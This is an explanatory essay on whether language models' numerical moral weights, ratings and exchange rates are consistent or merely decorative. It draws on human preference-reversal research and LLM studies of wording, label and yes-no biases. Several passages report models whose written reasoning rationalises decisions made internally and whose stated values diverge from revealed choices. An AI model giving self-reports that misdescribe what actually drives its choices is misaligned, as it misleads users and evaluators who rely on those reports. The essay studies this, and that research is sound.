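# Are the numerical moral tradeoff scores that language models produce consistent or decorative?

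## What is a numerical moral tradeoff score, and what would make it decorative?

A numerical moral tradeoff score is a number that expresses how much one moral consideration, act or outcome counts against another. Large language models will usually give such a number when asked. The number may reflect a stable priority that also shows up in the model's decisions, or it may be decorative, meaning that it looks plausible but has no connection to those decisions. Telling which is the case first requires knowing what kind of number it is.

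A *value weight* is a number for how much one consideration, such as honesty, counts against others in a decision. Suppose a user describes a colleague who wants help hiding a mistake from a client, and asks the model to divide one point among honesty, avoiding harm and loyalty according to how much each should count. The model might give honesty 0.50, avoiding harm 0.30 and loyalty 0.20. Researchers usually specify the format of the reply so that a program can read it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), the model has to return a JSON object that pairs each attribute with a numeric weight.

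An *option score* is a number that rates a whole act. For example, a language model might answer 3 when asked, "How morally acceptable is it to hide the mistake, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable)?"

An *exchange rate* equates quantities of two outcomes. For example, a model asked how many broken legs would be as bad as one death might answer 500. Some of the best-designed tests of such questions use money. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) give a model a description of what a person wants from a flight, an apartment or a hotel. They then ask for the most that person would pay for one item, or for the price change that would make two offers equally attractive. These questions aren't moral, and the model is estimating someone else's preferences, but the unit is clear because the answers are in dollars.

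All of these are *stated numbers*, which the model writes itself. Researchers compute a *fitted utility* from the model's choices. They give the model many forced choices (option A or option B, with no way to answer "equal" or "it depends") and find the set of numbers that best reproduces its picks. They can then compute exchange rates from those numbers. When *Utility Engineering* (2025) did this for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, lives in the United States came out well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. This ranking is a *revealed preference*, which is what the model's choices in concrete cases imply. It can differ from the model's *stated preference*, which is what the model says it values when asked in general terms. For example, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

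Some studies combine stated scores with inferred weights. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), the model wrote a score for each job candidate, mostly near 6.5, and the researchers used regression to estimate each attribute's weight in that score. Weights can also come from outside the model. The prompt in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) includes an importance score from 0 to 1 for each of 60 moral values and an instruction to judge by them.

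### What the digits have to satisfy

How much information the digit 6 carries depends on its scale. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) sorted scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information.

On an ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness, only the order matters, so relabelling 1, 2, 3 as 1, 2, 30 loses no information. On an interval scale, equal gaps stand for equal differences, but the zero is a convention. Centigrade converts to Fahrenheit by a formula of the form x′ = ax + b, so 20 degrees is not "twice as warm" as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero. The only change that preserves its information is multiplying by a constant, so "twice as long" holds in both inches and centimetres. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that users of this scheme ignore old criticisms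 and newer developments in data analysis. The scheme is still useful for checking what one may do with a moral score.

An option score from 1 to 7 is ordinal if the model gives higher scores to acts it treats as more acceptable. It is an interval score only if the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 5 to 6, and nothing in the question ensures that. Treating it as a ratio score is even less justified. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) study the human ratings that developers use to train models, and note that 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as 1 out of 5.

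Decision theorists have a standard way to construct an interval scale, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains with holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If they value a sure trip to Bangkok exactly as much as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The lottery gives the distances between the options a meaning that a rating alone doesn't provide.

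Weights and exchange rates have to meet stricter requirements. A weight of 0.50 against one of 0.25 implies that a one-point gain on the first consideration makes up for a two-point loss on the second. Exchange rates need a true zero (no injuries at all), and they have to be consistent when multiplied together. If one death equals 500 broken legs and one broken leg equals 4 broken fingers, one death must equal 2,000 broken fingers, provided the rates hold at every quantity.

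The distances between fitted utilities depend on an assumption about how the size of a difference relates to how often the model picks the better option, so the utilities are interval measurements only if that assumption holds. Whitfill and Slocum show where such an assumption can fail. People will choose a text without an obvious spelling error over the same text with it nearly every time, and they will choose sound medical advice over dangerous advice about as often, though the second difference matters far more.

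### How a small wobble reverses a decision

People who use weights and scores together usually multiply and add. Take the weights from the example above and two options with scores from 1 to 10 on each consideration:

| | Honesty | Avoiding harm | Loyalty | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | |
| Option A | 8 | 3 | 5 | 5.9 |
| Option B | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.6 |

Option A gets 0.50 × 8 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.20 × 5 = 5.9, and B gets 2.0 + 2.4 + 1.2 = 5.6, so A wins. If 0.05 of weight moves from honesty to avoiding harm, A drops to 5.65, B rises to 5.80, and B wins. A shift of about 0.034 is enough to change the winner. A model that gives honesty a weight of 0.50 in one conversation and 0.45 in the next has therefore recommended two different acts, though most readers would call the two answers close. One point of noise in a single score can also reverse the result. If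 A's honesty score were 7 instead of 8, A would lose by 5.4 to 5.6.

A weighted sum needs scores on at least an interval scale. If the scores are only ordinal, we can relabel every 3 as a 1 without changing what they mean, because 3 is the lowest score in the table and the order stays the same. But the relabelling lowers A's total to 5.3, so B wins.

All of this applies to human analysts too. The UK government's guidance for its analysts, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, gives an example in which the leading option is ahead by 85 to 78.5. Adding ten percentage points to the weight of one criterion, and taking them from two others, puts that option behind by 82.5 to 83. The guidance also forbids analysts from setting weights by importance alone. Safety is very important in a family car, but if every car on the list is about equally safe, it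 should have little weight in choosing among them. The weight has to reflect both how much the options differ and how much that difference matters. A model that answers "how important is honesty, from 0 to 1?" is rating importance, so even a consistent answer is not quite the weight needed for the sum.

An option that leads by three points will stay ahead despite variation of this size. But people tend to want help with close cases, where such variation can change which option scores higher.

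### Who relies on the numbers

Evaluators use these scores to describe what models value. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) profiles 106 models on ten dimensions of value, using their answers to 242 rating-scale items. Builders of decision-support tools use the scores too. Ford and colleagues list several systems that have a model turn a person's plain-language wishes into numerical or comparative judgments, then use those judgments to rank options or optimise. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) points to models already used as decision aids in criminal justice, hiring, law, medicine and national security, where decisions routinely trade one moral value against another.

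Model judges are language models that grade the output of other models. Their scores are often compared with a cutoff, so a small shift in scores can greatly change how many outputs pass. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines how earlier scores distort a judge's score on code, creative writing, factual answers and summaries. It counts a score of 4.0 or more as acceptance. In one test condition, the acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points for Claude-4.5-Sonnet and by 3 for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, although the mean score in each task category moved by about a third of a point or less.

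### Six tests

Six tests can show whether a moral number deserves this kind of use. They run roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

1. **Repeatability.** Ask the same question in a fresh conversation and see whether 0.50 comes back. This comes first because random error limits everything after it. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the arithmetic: if a measure has a reliability of 0.40 (the correlation between two rounds of the same test), its correlation with any behaviour can reach at most √0.40, or about 0.63, even when the researchers measure the behaviour perfectly.
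2. **Agreement across formats.** Two equivalent ways of asking should give the same answer, a property that economists call *procedure invariance*. In the money experiments of Ford and colleagues, the gap between the top prices for two flights should match, after an adjustment for list prices, the price change that makes the two offers equal. Averaging over many calls reduces random noise but leaves a persistent mismatch where it was.
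3. **Transitivity.** If the model prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. Otherwise, as Wasson and colleagues explain, no assignment of numbers can put the options in order. Passing is necessary and not sufficient: a process with no moral content at all could produce a tidy order.
4. **Monotonicity.** Making an option better should never make the model less likely to choose it. If option B now spares one more person from injury, B should not lose ground.
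5. **Prediction.** The numbers should identify what the model goes on to choose, in cases that played no part in producing them. For value weights, *Self-Interpretability* (2025) does this by estimating the weights that a model's choices follow and comparing them with the weights that the model reports.
6. **Influence.** Change the number, hold everything else fixed, and the choice should move with it.

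A score can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others. It can be noisy and still predict a little, or be perfectly steady and predict nothing.

### Stable without predicting, predicting without causing

A memorised answer can produce the second case. Suppose a model has learned from its training text that honesty comes first. It could write 0.50 every time it is asked and still base its decisions on something else.

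Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found something close to this. Each of the 25 models rated itself 30 times on 300 statements about its own habits, such as caution and wordiness. The self-ratings had a correlation of at least .965 across runs, but their average correlation with people's ratings of the models' behaviour was .09. Direct questions and short scenarios about the same habits also put the models in unrelated orders. Wordiness was a partial exception, at .40, though with only 25 models that estimate is very uncertain. The statements were not about morals, but *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which does cover tests of morality, notes that few studies check both whether a score is reliable and whether it corresponds to behaviour. Studies that report high consistency have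 therefore often not tested whether the scores match behaviour.

A score that predicts a model's choices without influencing them is harder to spot. A barometer predicts rain but doesn't cause it, because falling air pressure leads to both the reading and the rain. Likewise, a single disposition inside a model could produce both the moral weight it writes and the option it picks, without the weight affecting the choice. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) show in *Therefore I am. I Think* that this is plausible. They could read a model's decision about whether to call an outside tool from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity to flip the decision, the written reasoning often rationalised the new one. A moral weight in such reasoning would agree with the choice but contribute nothing to it.

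A number that a model wrote in an earlier conversation cannot affect its choice in a new one, because the model can no longer see the number. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) argues that when a model cannot see its earlier ratings of feeling, a good fit between those ratings and its choices is no evidence that the feelings drove the choices. An experimental condition in which the model can see its ratings is more informative.

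Whether a fitted utility could explain a model's choices depends on what a preference is. Some economists treat a preference as nothing more than a pattern of choice. On that view, a utility summarises the choices, and it makes little sense to ask whether it caused them. Most philosophers and decision theorists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice, and one would then expect it to affect other behaviour too. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. Their fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then promised models either a high-utility or a low-utility outcome in return for the best essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation. Judges preferred the high-utility version 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. A direct appeal for effort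 won 76.8% of its comparisons, so prompting could change the quality of the work. The experiment tested effort, however, and doesn't establish what drives the choices themselves.

When a model states a number, researchers can change it in the text and measure the effect. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) add small random offsets to the quantities in a model's written reasoning on mathematics problems and measure how much its confidence in the answer changes. They call a step "decorative" when it has minimal causal effect on the answer. Over 30% of the reasoning steps of one large model, Kimi-K2.6, were decorative by this definition.

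A moral score is better called decorative when it neither predicts nor influences what the model chooses. Their standard would also call a score decorative if it predicts choices without affecting them. That seems too strict, because an evaluator can still use such a score to forecast how a model will act. But someone who reads "honesty 0.50" as the reason for a recommendation needs the score to have influenced the choice.

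## How consistent are the tradeoff numbers that people give?

People are the standard of comparison for a language model, and they fail several of the tests above. Psychologists and economists who study preference elicitation have asked people for prices, weights and exchange rates for more than fifty years. They have found that people's answers change with the form of the question, often in a predictable direction.

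### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In a *preference reversal*, someone chooses one option but puts a higher value on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, produced such reversals with pairs of bets whose expected values (the average payoff over many plays) were nearly the same. One pair looked like this:

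| | Chance of winning | Amount to win | Amount to lose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students chose between a safe bet and a long shot in each of several pairs. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket for each bet. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it, but 127 of the students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Indifference doesn't explain these reversals, because students who chose the safe bet rated the strength of their preference at about 3.1 out of 4 whether or not they later reversed it.

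Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people price a bet by starting from the amount to win and adjusting downward, but not far enough. A 99% chance of $4 needs almost no adjustment, while a 33% chance of $16 needs a lot. On average, students priced the safe bets 7 cents below their expected value and the long shots $3.56 above it. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. In a second experiment, with 49 pairs, the relative size of the long shot's prize predicted which bet people priced higher (a correlation of .55) but not which one they chose (−.03). The amounts people could lose affected their choices but not their prices.

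Careless mistakes alone do not explain these answers. Suppose each student has one true preference, a proportion p of these preferences favour the safe bet, and students sometimes answer wrongly, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. We can then calculate p(1 − p) from the frequencies of the four possible combinations of answers. The first experiment gave 0.295, but p(1 − p) can never exceed 0.25. The nearest possible value of p is 0.5, which implies equally many reversals in both directions. In fact, 42.5% of the responses combined choosing the safe bet with pricing the long shot higher, and only 3.1% combined choosing the long shot with pricing the safe bet higher.

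The effect persisted when students played the bets for real money. Fourteen students played them on a roulette wheel, after long instructions and repeated chances to reconsider, and eleven still reversed at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview with one student who had priced the long shot at 550 points and the safe bet at 400, yet always chose the safe bet. Lichtenstein sold him the long shot for 550, swapped it for the safe bet he preferred, and bought that back for 401. This left him with neither bet and 149 fewer points, and she could repeat the cycle indefinitely. He saw the problem, but said that 399 wouldn't reflect what the long shot was worth to him. Of the 11 students interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about this "money pump", and two refused.

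### Lives against money

*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) found a conflict similar to the one over bets in a moral question about traffic deaths. About 600 people a year were dying on Israel's roads. Programme X would reduce that to 500 at a cost of $55 million a year, and Programme Y would reduce it to 570 for $12 million. Of the respondents asked to choose between the two, 67% picked X.

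In a task called *matching*, other respondents saw the same two programmes with one cost missing and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally attractive. Someone who writes $40 million for X must think that $55 million is too much, and so should prefer Y. Only 4% of the matching answers implied a preference for X, although most people who chose between the programmes picked X, at an extra cost of about $614,000 for each additional life saved.

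Tversky and his coauthors called this the *prominence effect*. People favour the option that is better on the most important attribute more when they choose than when they match. Tversky and his coauthors explained this by saying that "it saves more lives" is a ready reason for a choice, whereas matching makes people weigh one quantity against another. The two tasks would therefore give very different estimates of what a life is worth to these respondents, and the data alone aren't enough to determine which is right.

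According to *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, judgments of how strongly people prefer one option favor the most important attribute, much as choices do. Money-equivalent values behave more like matching, and rating scales fall in between. An option score and an exchange rate can therefore disagree even when the person giving them is careful. Answers can also conflict when people give no numbers. Abellan and colleagues (2024) had people order health states by choosing between them and by ranking them, and found reversals at rates from 1.5% to 33%.

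### Importance weights that ignore the range

A different problem with weights is that people who state them directly mostly don't adjust them for how much the options differ. If the safety gap between the best and worst car halves, the weight on safety should halve too, before the analyst rescales the weights to add up to one.

Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking for weights. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports the results on an index from 0 (no adjustment for range) to 1 (full adjustment). Direct importance ratings scored 0.12, swing weighting scored 0.62, and trade-off questions, which ask how much of one attribute a person would give up for another, scored between 0.63 and 0.78.

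Swing weighting asks people to weigh each attribute over the range it covers among the options. The person imagines an option with the worst level of every attribute on the list, and says which attribute they would most like to raise to its best level. That swing gets 100 points, and the others get points in proportion. Suppose two ways of telling a client about a mistake differ in honesty only over whether they mention a date, but one of them would get a colleague fired. Someone could rate honesty as the more important value in general and still give the larger swing weight to avoiding harm, because the two messages differ much more in harm than in honesty.

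An index of 0.62 can still lead to a bad decision. In Monat's example, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The analyst rescales each attribute so that the best car scores 10 and the worst scores 0, which makes a price difference of only $200 span the whole scale. With unadjusted weights, the cheapest car beats the most expensive by 7.0 to 3.0, although the most expensive is better in every other respect. With fully adjusted weights, the most expensive car wins easily. With weights adjusted to an index of 0.62, the cheapest still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94.

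Monat concludes that analysts should stop asking people to adjust their weights and instead fix the ends of each scale at the best and worst values the person can imagine, so that an ordinary importance weight fits the scale. Fischer prefers swing and trade-off methods, but suggests that people who rate importance may supply their own context. If so, someone who says how much honesty matters may be answering sensibly, but with a range in mind that runs from white lies to fraud.

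### Counting patients and lives

Health economists ask people directly for moral exchange rates. *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* describes one method, the *person trade-off* question. One programme gives a stated health gain to a stated number of patients, and the respondent says how many patients a second programme, with a different gain, would have to treat to be equally good.

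These rates should multiply, but Schwarzinger, Lanoë and colleagues (2004) report in *Lack of multiplicative transitivity in person trade-off responses* that people's answers generally don't. In *The person trade-off method and the transitivity principle*, Dolan and Tsuchiya likewise found very few individual answers that followed from two others, although their results suggest that the rates may multiply correctly on average among people whose answers are consistently ordered. Published rates can look more consistent than people's original answers. According to *Preferences and person trade-offs*, the exercises behind the Global and US Burden of Disease projects, which estimate how much health people lose to different conditions, made participants revise any pair of answers that broke a particular mathematical relationship.

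People can also be insensitive to the number of lives. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Taken literally, these answers imply that a life in the larger group is worth less than a tenth of one in the smaller. The respondents seem to have judged the share of people saved.

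In other cases people ignore numbers on principle. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public about which of two patients should receive a kidney, for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). Some participants thought it mattered whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One of them, comparing one child who might lose a parent with two, said that "the suffering is enormous in both situations". A model that gives the second child as much weight as the first would misdescribe this person's view, and it would be odd to call the view a measurement error.

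Some people will not trade at all. Baron and Spranca (1997) used the term *protected values* for values that people refuse to trade off against others, especially against money. They found that people also tended to be indifferent to quantity when such values were involved, so that one violation seemed as bad as many. In the survey reported in *Who should receive treatment?*, respondents could give up some benefit to one group of patients to benefit another. Only 47.1% were willing to trade between children and the elderly, and 42.0% between maximising health and limiting inequality. Some who refused may not have held a protected value but simply seen the two groups as equal. Either way, an average exchange rate based on those who traded leaves out more than half of the respondents. If the survey had required a number, the others would presumably have written one, but it would not have represented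 their view.

### Do people know their own weights?

Even a person with stable weights might not be able to report them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little access to the causes of their choices and instead explain those choices with plausible theories. In one example, shoppers judging four identical pairs of stockings in a row preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked.

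*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found much better self-knowledge. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that varied on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 for films, where participants had to watch the trailer of one of their picks. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

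About half of the participants in the home studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the average correlations fell only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82. The researchers also paid observers to infer the weights from another person's choices. The observers' correlations were 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films, so participants probably knew something they couldn't have learned by watching their own choices. Participants were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, such as considering only one attribute.

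The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers missed an influence that nobody would think of as a reason. Morris and colleagues asked participants about attributes listed on the screen, after telling them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. People may well know how much they cared about kitchens without knowing that the order of the listings swayed them. The rental study is the more relevant precedent for value weights, although its choices were about homes and films and involved no moral conflict. *Self-Interpretability* uses a similar comparison on language models.

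The kidney interviews come closer to measuring moral weights, and their results are less encouraging. After deciding between several pairs of patients, participants read descriptions of five ways of making such decisions. Many said their own method was closest to giving each feature a priority weight and adding up the weights. But when the interviewers followed up, these participants could say only that one feature counted for more than another, and they gave no precise weights.

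Their explanations suggest why. One participant gave waiting time more weight in one comparison than in another because the patients were closer on everything else. Another ignored a two-year difference in waiting time as too small to matter. These people were adjusting for the range as they chose, so they may have had no single number to report. People fail to make this adjustment when they rate importance directly.

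### Constructed, or measured with error?

Many psychologists conclude from findings like these that people *construct* their preferences while answering. On this view, the respondents to the traffic question worked out an exchange rate between lives and dollars from whatever the task brought to their attention, rather than recalling one they already had.

Alternatively, people may have real preferences that their answers measure with error. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, which compares how Americans and GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, choose between pairs of life stories. They assume that each person has fixed preferences over whole lives and makes choices that reflect them with some randomness. People who returned for a second survey saw one of their earlier pairs again, which gives a simple measure of how noisy the choices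 are.

The disagreement affects how to interpret an average of repeated answers. If people have a real preference and report it with random error, averaging will recover it, but if they construct the answer when asked, the average describes only what one question format produces.

Random error alone cannot explain the bets, as the arithmetic above shows. The students might still have real preferences if the error is partly systematic. For example, a student might really prefer the safe bet but set too high a price on the long shot because of its prize. In that case, people who see the conflict should usually be able to tell which answer was the mistake. Six of the 11 students that Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed quickly changed an answer. But the student in the transcript could find no answer he was happy to change, and another said he was using "two different models" and wouldn't change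 them. While explaining their reasons, four of the 20 people in the kidney interviews changed their minds about whether a feature mattered at all, which looks more like forming a preference than misreporting one.

The high correlations in the rental study are the best evidence for real preferences, since weights that participants made up when asked to report them would not match a hundred earlier choices so well. Participants could still have settled on their weights during the first few choices and then stuck to them. Most had probably also chosen a place to live before, whereas hardly anyone has had to decide how many broken legs are as bad as one death. Their answers to that question probably depend a lot on how it is asked.

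## Does a model give the same moral rating when the wording changes?

Unlike people, language models normally keep no memory of earlier conversations, so researchers can ask a model the same moral question many times, then change one word and ask it many times again. Comparing the two sets of answers lets them separate the effect of the wording from chance variation.

Suppose a model rates how acceptable it is to hide a mistake from a client, on a scale from 1 to 7. Five runs of one wording give 4, 5, 3, 4 and 4, which average 4. Five runs of an equivalent wording give 3, 2, 3, 4 and 3, which average 3. The variation within each set is random, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, and averaging more runs reduces its effect. The average of 100 answers has a standard error of 0.7/√100, or 0.07. But the one-point gap between the wordings is systematic, so the averages would still be about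 4 and 3 after 10,000 runs of each.

Averaging the ratings from the two wordings gives 3.5. This cancels the effect of wording only if the two versions shift the rating by the same amount in opposite directions, and they may not.

### How much do answers vary by chance?

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured chance variation on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models gave verdicts on who was at fault, not numerical ratings. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs for 96.1% of posts, and DeepSeek V3 for 86.6%.

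The researchers then made small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, and 7.5% of verdicts changed. They consider this within the range of chance, because on average 8.3% of posts got mixed verdicts across three identical runs. That comparison slightly favors the models, because a post counts as mixed if any of the three runs differs, so random variation is more likely to show up there than in a single run of an edited post. For GPT-4.1, the edits changed 7.3% of verdicts, while only 3.9% of posts got mixed verdicts on repetition. The edits therefore probably had a small effect of their own.

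Repeating a question also helps predict which verdicts will change when a post is edited. When a model's verdicts on a post varied a lot between runs, an edit was roughly twice as likely to change the verdict as when they varied little.

In an early survey, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) separated variation due to chance from variation due to wording. They gave 28 models 1,367 scenarios with two possible actions each, and asked about each scenario in six forms, using three question templates with the actions in both orders. A model that picks an action half the time overall might do so under every form, or it might always pick the action under three forms and never under the other three. To distinguish these cases, they measured the uncertainty within each form and, separately, how far each form's answers were from the average over all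 forms. Some models were uncertain even in easy cases, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and some of these were uncertain because they were sensitive to the wording.

### Ratings on a scale

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) varied the instructions for rating the nine statements of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five statements concern impartial beneficence, such as a duty to give away money one doesn't need, and four concern instrumental harm, such as torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. Fifteen models rated each statement ten times under each of six instructions. Some instructions used words and others numbers, some listed agreement first, and some reversed the numbers so that 7 meant "strongly disagree".

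In a check with a single statement, GPT-3.5's answers differed across the six instructions by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.02). The benchmark deals with this by averaging over all six. If a model favours high numbers whatever they mean, it might answer 6 on the ordinary scale and 6 on the reversed one, which converts back to 2, so the average is 4. Averaging cancels the bias, but it gives this model the same score as one that answered "neither agree nor disagree" every time.

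The spread of the answers can distinguish these cases. Marraffini and colleagues judged 25 of their 30 measurements (15 models, two groups of statements) to be consistent, using a cutoff they chose by eye from a histogram. The five they rejected had standard deviations between 2.28 and 2.76. A model picking numbers from 1 to 7 at random would have a standard deviation of 2, so these models often gave answers near opposite ends of the scale. Some of the accepted measurements had standard deviations not far below 2. GPT-4 averaged 2.04 on instrumental harm with a standard deviation of 1.75, while ordinary people averaged 3.31 with a standard deviation of 1.22.

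These figures pool different statements, instructions and runs, so even a consistent model can have a large spread. For example, a model that always rated torture 1 and collateral damage 5 would have one. The researchers also ran the test at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's output least random. Most spreads stayed about the same, and GPT-4's rose to 1.89. Chance therefore explains little of the spread, but the published figures don't show how much comes from the statements and how much from the instructions.

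Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, isolates the effect of the question's form in much newer models. Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning. Each configuration rated both courses of action in a set of moral dilemmas under 24 conditions, which varied the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), its direction and the wording. Huang rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted one course's rating from the other's to get a stance between −1 and 1. With chance variation removed, the median spread of the stance across equivalent forms was 0.139, and no configuration exceeded 0.211. Ranking the dilemmas by stance also gave much the same order from one form to another.

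A spread of 0.139 is about 7% of the length of that scale, or about 0.6 of a point on a scale from 1 to 10. Lowering Option A's honesty score by that much would be just enough to reverse the close decision between Options A and B in the earlier example. For decisions that are less close, ratings from these models look steady enough to use.

### Labels and order

A model's answers can be much less steady when it must choose between two options. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined a study that had asked models which group of people or animals a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" reversed almost all of Llama 2 7B's apparent preferences. With the new labels, the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer.

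The original preferences looked real because of how the earlier study arranged its options. In about three quarters of the pairs that set pets against humans, choosing Case 1 spared the pets, so a model that favoured the label "Case 1" regardless of content would seem to value pets above people.

Oh and Demberg balanced the options and compared answers across 16 versions of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 versions in 12.61% of dilemmas, and three smaller models did so in 1.28%, 0.01% and 0%. The test is strict, because a model that changed one answer in five, independently for each version, would give 16 matching answers only 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%, of the time.

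Llama 3.1 70B changed some of its answers after prompt edits that gave no reason to spare a different group. Using a different separator between the parts of the prompt changed about 11% of answers, though some of that is probably chance. Swapping the labels, so that the first scenario was "Case 2" and the second "Case 1", changed 37%.

Oh and Demberg conclude that the models cannot reason morally in dilemmas. Their results also fit a narrower explanation, that the labels override only weak preferences. The models did well across prompts when one option killed people and the other killed no one. In the dilemmas, Llama 3.1 70B was most consistent about saving more lives and about saving humans over pets.

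### Answering "no" to both questions

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models tended to answer "no" to moral questions however they were phrased. 404 Media gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. Anyone who answers "no" to one of the questions "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" should answer "yes" to the other.

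Cheung and colleagues also found *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing over acting. In their first study, which compared models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, this bias was stronger in the models. Their second study, with 490 participants, confirmed this and also found the bias towards "no" in every model except GPT-4o, but not in people. They traced both biases to the fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot.

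Omission bias and a bias towards "no" both lead a model to answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call. Asking whether to stay separates them, because a model with pure omission bias says "yes" and a model biased towards "no" says "no" again. The difference also matters morally. Many people think causing harm is worse than allowing it, so omission bias could reflect a moral view, even if the models apply it more strongly than people do. However, no plausible moral view makes the right act depend on whether "yes" stands for leaving or staying.

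Huang shows how to measure the bias and the underlying stance from the same pair of questions. Suppose a model says "yes" 30% of the time when asked whether it approves of an act, and "no" 80% of the time when asked whether it opposes the same act. Both answers endorse the act, so the endorsement rates are 0.3 and 0.8. The difference, 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, is the bias, which is towards "no". The sum minus one, 0.3 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.1, is the stance, which is slightly in favour. An evaluator who asked only the first question would have reported that the model opposed the act 70% of the time.

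A model's pull towards "yes" or "no" may come from the word itself, from its position among the options, or from a tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these causes by printing the options in both orders and by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the total pull was −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, with −0.70 due to the word and −0.21 to position. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a pull of only −0.08, so it would have passed the usual flipped-question check, but with neutral labels it had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. All 23 configurations showed at least one of these effects, and asking a model to reason changed the mix of effects without removing them.

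These biases matter for numbers too, because any pull that researchers fail to balance in forced choices can end up in the fitted utilities.

### Does a moral rating measure only morality?

A model can give stable ratings and still mix different kinds of value, such as morality and grammar. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested for this by writing sentences about very good and very bad acts, each in four versions with different numbers of grammatical errors. Models rated the sentences from −10 to 10 for morality and, separately, for grammar. People's average ratings for the two were almost uncorrelated (.05), but the correlation was much higher in several open models, including Qwen2.5 7B (.46) and Gemma 3 27B (.40). For grammar, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a sentence about paying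 for clean water in villages.

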